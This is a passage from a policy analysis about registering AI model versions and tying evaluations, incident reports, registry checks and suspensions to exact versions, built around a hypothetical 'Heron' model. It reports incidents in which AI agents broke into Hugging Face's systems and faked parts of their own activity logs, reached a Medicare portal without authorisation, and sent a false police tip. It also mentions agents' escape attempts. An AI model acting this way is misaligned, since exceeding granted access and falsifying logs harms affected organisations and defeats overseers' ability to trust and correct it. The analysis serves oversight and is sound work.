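Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so anyone with a copy of record 17 could tell if someone had rewritten record 16. The record needs a separate "trained from" field because a version isn't always trained from the one before it. If Northlake withdrew version 17 after the dosing error and trained version 18 from version 16, record 18 would contain the hash of record 17 but list version 16 under "trained from."

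The history of names answers the hospital's question. The weeks before its complaint might look like this:

| From (UTC) | "heron-latest" led to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | 0042-15 | Release, with the safety report |
| 24 March, 14:00 | 0042-16 | Update |
| 7 April, 10:00 | 0042-17 for 10% of requests, 0042-16 for the rest | Trial |
| 9 April, 10:00 | 0042-17 | Update |
| 15 April, 08:00 | 0042-15 | Return to an earlier version |

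If Heron gave the wrong dose on 13 April, it was running version 17 at the time. The last row adds no new version, because Northlake only restored an old one. OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o would have produced the same kind of row. A registry that recorded only new versions would have shown the faulty update as still in use.

If the dose came on 8 April, the history narrows the answer to two versions but doesn't show which one. To identify the version, Northlake would have to attach the version number to every answer. SpaceXSI already does something like this for one of its image models. When a request uses a retired name, some of its interfaces report the model that actually produced the picture.

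The history should include changes a developer has scheduled. In *Clarification needed*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a user asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version behind it shut down, and what it would then point to. The answer was in OpenAI's schedule, which gives both names the same shutdown date. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a registry could collect them automatically and warn the hospital's supplier.

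Changes to instructions, filters and serving software don't belong in the version chain, since Northlake might make several a day. The company could keep a dated log of them and send the registry one 32-byte commitment to the log each day. If Anthropic had done this in the spring of 2026, an investigator could have opened the log for 16 April, seen the new instruction beside the new model, and verified that nobody had edited the log since. The log would show the faults of August 2025 less directly, because it could list each change to the serving software, but the engineers didn't know their changes had introduced faults.

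### What developers should keep

Developers can retire models before anyone thinks to investigate them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, three for specialised variants, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name. A patient who sued over advice from such a model would often find the model gone by the time the case reached court.

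Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 was the first to go through the company's full retirement process, in January 2026. This promise is voluntary and covers only one company's models. A legal duty to preserve weights should cover every version that outsiders used, including those in service for only three days.

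The version chain and the history of names take up so little space that the registry can keep them permanently. Developers should keep full submissions, test results and the log of instructions for ten years after a version leaves service, close to the period in the EU's voluntary code. They should keep the weights for at least five years, together with the templates and the serving software, because no one could reproduce the faults of 2025 from the weights alone. If an incident report or a lawsuit names a version, its developer should keep everything until the case ends.

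Storing an 800 GB version costs about $200 a year, so Northlake would eventually pay $52,000 a year to store 260 versions. If it updated Heron every five hours, it would have 8,760 versions after five years and pay about $1.75 million a year. The law could let such a developer keep only one version a day from those more than 12 months old, plus any named in a report, which would cut the cost to about $640,000 a year. An investigator who arrived too late for the exact version would have to use one from a few hours earlier or later, and could tell from the hash that it wasn't the same.

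## Linking evaluations and incident reports to model versions

Numbering every version of Heron helps only if the people who test models and the people who report harm use the numbers. In 2026, the incident forms required by law in New York and California had no field for the model version. Developers and officials spent weeks working out which model had acted in some of the year's best-known incidents.

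### What an evaluation result covers

An evaluation measures one version of a model in one set-up. Suppose testers asked version 0042-15, the Heron that Northlake released on 3 March, 400 questions about drug doses, and it never recommended ten times the right dose. Even for that version, the result doesn't rule out the mistake. A model that made it in 0.75% of answers would have about a 5% chance of answering all 400 questions without making it. A hospital that asked such a model 2,000 dosing questions a month could expect 15 dangerous answers a month.

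The set-up includes the system instructions, filters, tools, reasoning effort, sampling settings and the number of attempts the testers allowed. If Heron solves a hacking exercise in 5% of attempts, it has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20). A report that gives either figure without the number of attempts is hard to compare with others.

Evaluators often test a model in a set-up that customers never see. OpenAI (2026) says it estimates a model's greatest hacking ability by running the tests without the filters that block high-risk requests in its public products. This is a sensible way to learn what the weights can do if someone gets past the filters, but it reveals little about how the filtered product behaves.

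A finding that a model *can* do something usually remains true after more changes than a finding that it *won't*. If testers turn off the filters and find that Heron 3 can break into a company's network, every product built on Heron 3 probably has that underlying ability, including the bank's fine-tuned copy. But a looser filter or a day of fine-tuning can invalidate a finding that Heron 3 refuses to do so.

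| Change since the test | What probably still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New serving software, same weights | Nearly everything | A small sample, to catch faults like Anthropic's in 2025 |
| New system instructions | Abilities measured with safeguards off | Accuracy and refusals |
| Looser filters | Abilities and accuracy | Refusals |
| New tools | Answers given without the tools | Whatever the model can now do by itself |
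| Quantization | Most results | Any score close to a safety limit |
| Fine-tuning | Most abilities, but few refusals | Anything that a safety decision relied on |

Retesting can also easily miss small drops in performance. If Heron scores 90% on 300 questions, the margin of error is about 3.4 points in either direction, which is larger than the three-point drop that led Anthropic to withdraw an instruction from its programming tool in April.

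Readers of a safety document also need to know what the evaluators examined and the limits of their review. OpenAI's statement cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, as evidence about "models such as GPT-5.6 Sol". It gives the product name but not the version or settings, so a reader would have to look for them in the Institute's report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, for their August report on OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it responded. An evaluation record should list such limits beside the version, because later readers may otherwise mistake a narrow review for a full one.

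### What the incident forms include

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which, in the text published by the New York State Senate, means one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in which the model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without human oversight or evaded control;
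- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 uses a similar threshold, and both states require the same four items in a report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code gives the details.

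| | New York | California | EU, under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model involved, the response and a root-cause analysis, among others |
| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours | No separate rule |
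| Model | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Version | Not required | Not required | Not required |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The EU code's shortest deadline is for disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

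Of the three, only the EU requires the model's name. "Heron 3" would probably be enough, since the Commission would treat the March and April versions of Heron as one model.

Neither American state would learn through these forms about the wrong dose that harmed the hospital's patient, because it injured only one person and nobody lost control of the model. In the EU it could count as a serious incident. If the supplier's assistant were a medical device in the United States, the report would go to the FDA with a code that identifies the supplier's product, not the Heron model inside it.

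New York and California could add a version field without much difficulty. New York's Act lists what the reporting mechanism must include. The list appears to set a minimum, so the office that runs the mechanism could presumably ask for more. Both states let developers amend their reports, but a developer that first reported the version as unknown and identified it a month later would have no clear duty to tell the state. The version field would therefore need its own rule requiring updates.

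In October, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An attack in which an outsider's instructions were the main cause doesn't count. The agencies also define near misses and call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a reconstruction of what the agents did.

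### Which model acted in the summer's incidents

In mid-July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure. It had recovered more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then identified the models in stages:

1. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards in an internal evaluation.
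2. On 28 July it described the second model as an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. It had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.
3. In late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributed the incident mainly to an internal-only model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A reporter filling in a version field on 16 July could only have written "unknown". By 21 July the best entry would have been two models, and by the end of August it would have been two models with one mainly responsible. The form should therefore accept "unknown", ask how the reporter identified the version, and keep every revision.

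The prototype exposes a gap in the version chain, where a record begins with the first request from outside the company. A model that never left OpenAI's laboratory would have no record, although it contributed more to the incident than its publicly available counterpart. Developers could send the registry a hash for every internal model that runs as an agent, and the registry could keep each hash confidential until an incident report cited it. The developer should compute the hash when the model first runs, because a hash computed after an incident would only identify the file the company chose to preserve.

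OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance institute GovAI. In California, a senior emergency services official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. That reading is defensible because nobody died, but the law's deception category could arguably apply. METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than provoke deception. Whether the category applies would depend on whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. A narrow reading of that requirement would keep many of the most informative incidents out of the state's records, which is one reason GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses.

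The Australian case shows how much time can pass at each step. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from government emails:

| Date | Event | Days since the incident |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gains unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of runs | 54 |
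| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a mailbox for tips from the public | 84 |

If the deadlines had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule and by 27 August under California's. OpenAI wrote on 10 September that "an OpenAI model" was responsible, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It said it had found no sign that the model had reached patient-level records. Information Age describes the agent as internal and without the usual safeguards of public models. The agency had no identifier with which to ask whether the same version had visited other government sites or was still running. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorized access to Australian government websites and for its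 handling of the response.

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legislators could require from the start that these reports identify the model version involved.

Anthropic has had similar delays. Hoefer reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. An incident record needs all three dates, because the version running when a company discovers an incident may be several releases newer than the one that caused it.

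### Two records with the same version number

The registry could hold one kind of record for evaluations and another for incidents, with the same four identifying fields in both: version, deployment, configuration and date. For Heron they might look like this:

| Field | Evaluation record | Incident record |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 0042-15 | 0042-17 |
| How the filer knows | Testers hashed the weights | Northlake's API returned the code with the answer |
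| Deployment | Northlake's test service | D-88213, the hospital's dosing assistant |
| Configuration | Commitment to instructions, filters, tools and settings | Commitment to the same items on the day |
| Date | 24 to 27 February | Happened 13 April, found 14 April, reported 15 April |
| What happened | 400 dosing questions, one attempt each, no tenfold errors | One tenfold overdose, one patient harmed |
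| Limits | English only, no access to patient records | Supplier's full log not yet checked |

The deployment number should mean nothing to outsiders. The supplier would keep the list linking D-88213 to the hospital, and an official could ask for it after an incident. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose something similar for AI agents. A third-party registry would give each agent an identifier that works like a license plate, and could trace the agent to a responsible person when necessary. Each agent would also carry an "agent bill of materials" listing its underlying models and evaluations. If the bill gave version numbers instead of product names, it would provide most of the information needed to link evaluations and incidents to model versions.

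Whoever runs an evaluation should file the record. If Northlake filed records for outside testers, it could leave out the evaluations that went badly. The record could have a short public part with the model version, the tester and the date, and a confidential part with the scores.

### Following one wrong dose

Suppose a nurse complains to the supplier on 14 April that the assistant recommended ten times the right dose of a blood thinner the day before. The supplier and the regulator could trace the answer like this:

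1. The supplier finds the answer in its log by patient, time and text. The log shows the code 0042-17 and the configuration in force.
2. The regulator opens the registry record for 0042-17 and finds its weight hash. The dosing evaluation in Northlake's March safety report covers 0042-15.
3. Northlake produces the archived weights for version 17. An inspector hashes them, and the result matches the registry.
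4. The inspector restarts the old version, checks it against the stored reference answers, and asks the nurse's question 500 times with the supplier's instructions in place.
5. The inspector repeats this without the supplier's instructions, then with versions 15 and 16.

Suppose version 17 gives the tenfold dose 10 times in 500 with the supplier's instructions and 9 times without them, while versions 15 and 16 never do. The supplier's instructions are then probably not the cause. If versions 16 and 17 made the mistake equally often, the chance that all ten errors made with the instructions would come from version 17 is only about 1 in 1,000. Northlake had not yet introduced the fault when the testers examined the model in February, so their report was sound, but it described a model that the hospital had stopped using three weeks before the overdose.

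The same number can be used to find everyone else who may have had a bad answer. The name history shows that "heron-latest" pointed to version 17 between 7 and 15 April, and Northlake's billing records identify the customers who called it in that period. If the hospital asked 600 such dosing questions while version 17 was in use, a 2% error rate implies about 12 wrong doses, though anything from about 6 to 22 is plausible because the rate comes from only 10 errors out of 500. Hospital staff would have a list of 600 answers to check instead of a general warning about Heron.

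The regulator would also search the registry for versions derived from 0042-17. Northlake trained version 18 from version 16, so it didn't inherit version 17's weights, though a test should confirm that it is free of the fault. If another company had quantized version 17 and declared its parent, the search would find that model, and the inspector could test it with the same question. Finding a product that used the weights without declaring them would take a lineage test, because it wouldn't appear in the search.

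### When the link is uncertain

One answer can involve several models, as the Hugging Face incident did, so the incident record must allow more than one version and describe what each did. If the log doesn't show which model received a question, the record can still give the probability that each one caused the error. Suppose Northlake sends 30% of dosing questions to a smaller Heron that makes the tenfold error 6% of the time, and the rest to the main model, which makes it 0.5% of the time. Errors from the smaller model then appear in 1.8% of all dosing answers and errors from the main model in 0.35%. The smaller model therefore probably gave the bad answer, with odds of about five to one, but the record should still name both.

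Companies delete logs to save money or protect privacy, and METR's finding shows that agents may alter them. The logs should be kept on a system that the model can't write to, with a daily commitment filed at the registry. GovAI also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. If the logs are gone, the history of names at least narrows the choice of versions. An investigator who has the exact question, answer and settings can also compute how likely each archived version was to write that answer word for word. If version 17 was 200 times as likely as version 16, that is good evidence for version 17, though weaker than a code recorded at the time.

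**Derivatives.** When the bank's fine-tuned Heron misleads a customer, the bank may have no duty to report it. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents with models below the frontier, and the bank is probably not a frontier developer. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both California and New York, but New York's office is only required to review developers' reports and may choose whether to review the public's. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on ordinary devices could power a self-spreading computer worm, whose activity would not appear in any developer's logs.

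An incident involving a derivative model should appear in the parent's record as "possible" until someone tests the parent. Marking Heron 3 as faulty would be unfair to Northlake if the bank's training data caused the problem, but leaving its record blank would hide the pattern if ten companies' fine-tuned versions all developed the same fault.

When several versions of a model share a fault, such as versions 17 and 40 both giving the wrong dose, the investigator needs to find where it began. Instead of testing all 52 versions from a year, the investigator can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat, which takes at most six rounds. This works only if the fault stayed in every later version once it appeared. If it comes and goes, someone has to test every version, and the registry should link the incident to the model family as well as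 to each version confirmed to have the fault.

### Sorting the reports

Regulators may receive far more reports than they can investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to triage AI incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Version numbers would help with triage. Forty reports that name the same version on the same day probably describe one problem, and an official can send them to one investigator. A report about a version still in service is usually more urgent than an equally serious report about one that Northlake withdrew last year.

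Comparing the number of incident reports can mislead if the versions answered different numbers of questions. Suppose hospitals send in 31 reports of wrong doses from version 17 and six from version 16. Version 17 answered 30 million questions and version 16 answered 80 million, so the rates are about 1.03 and 0.075 reports per million answers. Version 17's rate is roughly 14 times higher, although it has only about five times as many reports.

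Those totals could come from the "model deployment cards" that Hadfield and colleagues propose. AI companies would regularly publish figures on how their released models behave in use, such as misuse, reliability, cheating and attempts to get around safeguards. A second set would cover use inside the company, including escape attempts by agents. The companies already have most of the data, and the proposal lets them share some of it only with auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues suggest a card every quarter. If a model changes weekly, each card would average figures from 13 versions, which could hide a bad week. Northlake should break the figures down by version, at least in the regulator's copy.

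States also need to share reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A common version number would let California and New York recognize when two reports concern the same model. New York's annual summary, due from January 2028, will contain only anonymized and combined information, so hospitals won't learn from it which version of Heron to check.

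Companies may resist naming versions because, as Hoefer points out, a report about what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbors, which would give companies some protection if they report early and candidly. That protection could reasonably cover engineers' opinions about the cause, but it shouldn't cover the version number, the configuration or the dates, because the hospital needs those to find the other patients.

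## Checking registration at the point of use and suspending it

In the dosing case, the version number became useful only after a patient was harmed. If the supplier had to look up the number before relying on a model, officials could also use it to stop the use of a faulty version.

### A duty on buyers

In their 2023 commentary, Hadfield and colleagues proposed making it illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies to use an unregistered model. Hadfield now proposes penalties only for commercial buyers who fail to verify that a model's registration is valid. The narrower rule is better, partly because McKernon and colleagues think prosecuting everyone who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. Makers of phones, search engines and software would still press developers to register if they faced fines themselves.

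Hadfield models registration checks on those that employers and banks already make. American employers can use E-Verify, a federal system, to confirm that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and they face penalties for knowingly employing someone who is not. Banks must establish who their customers are and where their money comes from. McKernon and colleagues add pharmacies, which must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner. In each case, a business that wants the transaction to go ahead carries out checks that the state would struggle to pay for.

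The duty would also give the state leverage over foreign developers, because their American customers can't ignore an American fine, even if a laboratory with no office or assets in the United States can.

Buyers will often not know whether a model needs to be registered, because the duty McKernon and colleagues propose covers only models above the registry's thresholds. A hospital supplier can't measure how much computation went into Heron, so if it found no entry for the model, it couldn't tell whether using it was legal. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to guarantee in their contracts that a model is either registered or exempt. The law could let the supplier rely on that guarantee unless it had reason to doubt it, and penalize Northlake if the guarantee was false. If the courts couldn't reach the developer, the buyer would probably have to bear the risk, because otherwise the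 duty would achieve nothing.

McKernon and colleagues would scale the fines to the buyer's use of the model and, for large organizations, to annual turnover. They would also delay the duty until six to twelve months after the registry opens, to give buyers time to learn about it.

### One check, step by step

Suppose the supplier's dosing assistant calls "heron-latest". The alias doesn't reveal the version in advance, so the check has to follow the answer:

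1. Northlake's API returns the answer together with the code 0042-17.
2. The supplier's software holds the answer back and sends the registry the code and a random number it has just generated.
3. The registry looks up the entry and replies with the code, the status "valid", the time, an expiry time and the same random number. It signs the reply with its secret key.
4. The software verifies the signature with the registry's public key and confirms that the code and random number are the ones it sent. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old "valid" reply after a suspension.
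5. The software shows the nurse the dose and stores the signed reply beside it in the log.

If the status were "suspended", the software would discard the answer and call a version that was still valid. The log lets the supplier prove later that it checked. The reply shows only that version 17 had a valid registration, not that Northlake's servers were running it.

### Every call or once a day

Hadfield raises the possibility of a check at every API call. If Northlake handled 50 million requests a day, the registry would receive about 580 checks a second from Heron's customers, which is a manageable load. Outages are a bigger risk. A registry that worked 99.9% of the time would still be down almost nine hours a year, and during those hours no hospital could use an assistant built on Heron. The registry would also learn when and how often each customer used the model.

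A signed status that lasts 24 hours avoids most of this. Each customer could fetch one a day, or Northlake could fetch one for each version and attach it to every answer. A shared status can't include each customer's random number, so its expiry time has to limit the reuse of old replies.

| | Check at every call | Each customer fetches a daily status | Northlake attaches a daily status |
|---|---|---|---|
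| Requests to the registry per day | 50 million | 20,000, one per customer | 1 per version |
| Longest delay before a suspension takes effect | Seconds | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What the registry learns about customers | The time of every request | Who uses Heron | Nothing |
| Effect of a one-hour outage | Every customer stops | About 800 customers stop, unless they renew early | None, if Northlake renews early |

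The third arrangement looks best. If Northlake renewed the status every 12 hours, its customers wouldn't notice a registry outage of up to 12 hours. A suspension issued at 10:00 on Tuesday would take full effect by 10:00 on Wednesday, but Heron could give up to 50 million more answers before then.

### What happened to website checks

Browsers have tried two ways to check whether a website's certificate has been revoked. An organization called a certificate authority issues the certificate behind the browser's padlock, and can revoke it if someone steals the site's secret key. At first the authorities published lists of revoked certificates, but these became too large for every user to download each day. In 1999 engineers standardized the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets a browser ask about a single certificate.

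Ristić's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) explains why this failed. The authorities' servers were unreliable, so browsers ignored network problems and opened the site anyway. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, calls this behavior "fail open". It made the check pointless, because an attacker with a stolen key could block the query. Chrome stopped checking in 2012. Replies from several popular authorities Ristić surveyed also stayed valid for about seven days, so a thief could keep using a revoked certificate for up to a week.

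Website owners could have attached a recent reply to each connection, as Northlake would in the third arrangement, and could have told browsers to refuse connections without one. Firefox supported this, but Chrome and Safari didn't. Helme, a security researcher, adds that few owners wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control.

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because the authority could see from each query which site a visitor was opening. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second.

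Certificates that expire quickly are replacing much of revocation checking. In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, available to everyone, according to McPherrin's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (2026). ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, had said that its six-day certificates would contain no address for checking revocation. They remain optional because many website owners haven't automated renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives 90 days as the default, falling to 45 by February 2028, and industry rules will cap all certificates at 47 days from March 2029.

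A 24-hour status expires much sooner than anything ordinary websites use, but only a few developers would have to renew one, and they have capable engineers. Ristić thinks strict checks could still work in private settings where one party controls both ends. Northlake and its supplier are separate parties, but they have a contract, unlike a browser and a random website. The supplier's software could therefore refuse any answer with an expired status.

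A browser checks a certificate to protect its own user, but a supplier that checks Heron's status may have to switch off its own product, so some suppliers will be tempted to disable the check. The fines and the signed replies in the log are meant to deter them, and officials would have to inspect some logs.

### Suspension as an off-switch

Hadfield argues that the buyers' duty would let officials take a model out of use by suspending its registration. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the affected models, and customers would have to stop using them. If the registry recorded versions, officials could suspend version 17 and leave version 16 in service.

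In the dosing case, suspending the registration would have made little difference. The nurse complained on 14 April, and Northlake went back to an earlier version at 08:00 the next morning. Even if the regulator had suspended version 17 at noon on the 14th, some customers' registration statuses would have remained valid until noon on the 15th. A suspension matters more when the developer disputes the fault or would rather keep selling.

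**Open-weight copies.** If Northlake had published version 17's weights, a suspension would bind companies that sell access to copies, at least in the issuing country, but it wouldn't stop people from running the file on their own computers. The start-up's quantized copy has a different hash and would need its own suspension, which officials could issue only if they knew which model it was made from. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check a downloaded model it uses only internally, and notes that open models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 at the time. That is no longer very reassuring, because the best open models are now only months behind the frontier.

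**Internal use.** A model that Northlake runs only for its own researchers has no buyer, so nobody outside the company would check its status. The OpenAI prototype involved in July's break-in at Hugging Face was also internal. To stop the use of an internal model, officials need the power to order the developer directly.

**Services that depend on one model.** A hospital group may use Heron for discharge letters, emergency triage and doses, and stopping all three within a day could hurt more patients than the dosing fault. In March 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems. It allowed up to 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended on 2 September. On 25 September, Huamani's Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic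 a supply chain risk* (2026), still described the removal as continuing. Lawsuits may have slowed it.

A registry could use more than two statuses. "Valid until 1 June, no new customers" would give existing users time to switch models, while "suspended" would take effect within a day. Suppliers of critical services should test a fallback model in advance, preferably from another family, since an earlier model in the same family might share the fault.

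### A suspension in dispute

The Pentagon case also shows how officials might misuse an off-switch. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day.

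Two courts have judged the government's motives differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She called a parallel designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, two to one, under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think that a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions was the kind of risk the law covers.

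On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

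The exclusion covers only the department's systems and its contractors' defense work, and Anthropic could keep selling Claude to everyone else. Suspending a registration would cut off every commercial buyer in the country, so an official with a grudge could do far more damage that way.

### Is it a licence?

A registration that the state may suspend differs from a licence in who has to wait, though critics can fairly call it a licence under another name. If Northlake needed a licence, it would lose money while it waited for a slow official. With a registration, it can already sell Heron, and the state has to act and give reasons to stop it. Legislators could make the difference clearer by letting the registry office cancel entries only for missing or false information. A separate authority, answerable to a court, could order the office to stop signing the status of a dangerous version.

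Congress is already considering stronger measures. In a September draft, Senate negotiators sought to let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, which they say would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, has been revised since the summer and would not override stronger state laws.

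### The constitutional questions

An American developer could argue that a licence, or a registration that officials can suspend, restrains its speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of this argument and concludes that courts would mostly uphold approval rules for dangerous AI. That conclusion may be a little optimistic, since Mark and Scher support such rules.

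They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights. In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court protected code that programmers read and discuss, but not code that only instructs a machine. Weights resemble the second kind. The training algorithms that engineers write are probably protected, and so is text that a person produces with a model. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a model's output is speech.

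If a court found that speech was at stake, it would treat licensing as an *administrative prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Such a scheme can survive if it has clear standards and prompt decisions, and if the courts can review a refusal and the government has to justify it. Rules that don't depend on what is said face a lighter test, which plain registration should pass. A federal appeals court has upheld a requirement that sellers of software giving trading advice register with the federal commodities regulator.

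Suspension is harder to defend if the reason is what the model writes, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A court could then require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training for designated terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. An order that named one version and one dangerous capability would look much narrower than an order against a whole company.

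Lin's finding of retaliation doesn't depend on whether weights are speech. If officials suspended Heron because Northlake's chief executive had criticized them, they would be punishing the executive's speech. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, so the law on this point is unsettled too.

Mark and Scher think due process would rarely be an obstacle, but they advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Suspension takes something away from a registered developer, so the developer should get notice and a hearing, beforehand if possible and within days if not. Mark and Scher also conclude that agencies would need a new statute to require approval for models. Agencies would probably need one to suspend models too.

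Speed is the hardest safeguard to provide. The appeals court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's decision, while version 17 of Heron was in service for only eight days. A developer that won such a case would usually regain the right to sell a model that customers no longer wanted. Congress could make suspensions expire after 14 days unless a judge extended them, just as the daily status expires. A mistaken official could then cost Northlake two weeks' sales of one version.
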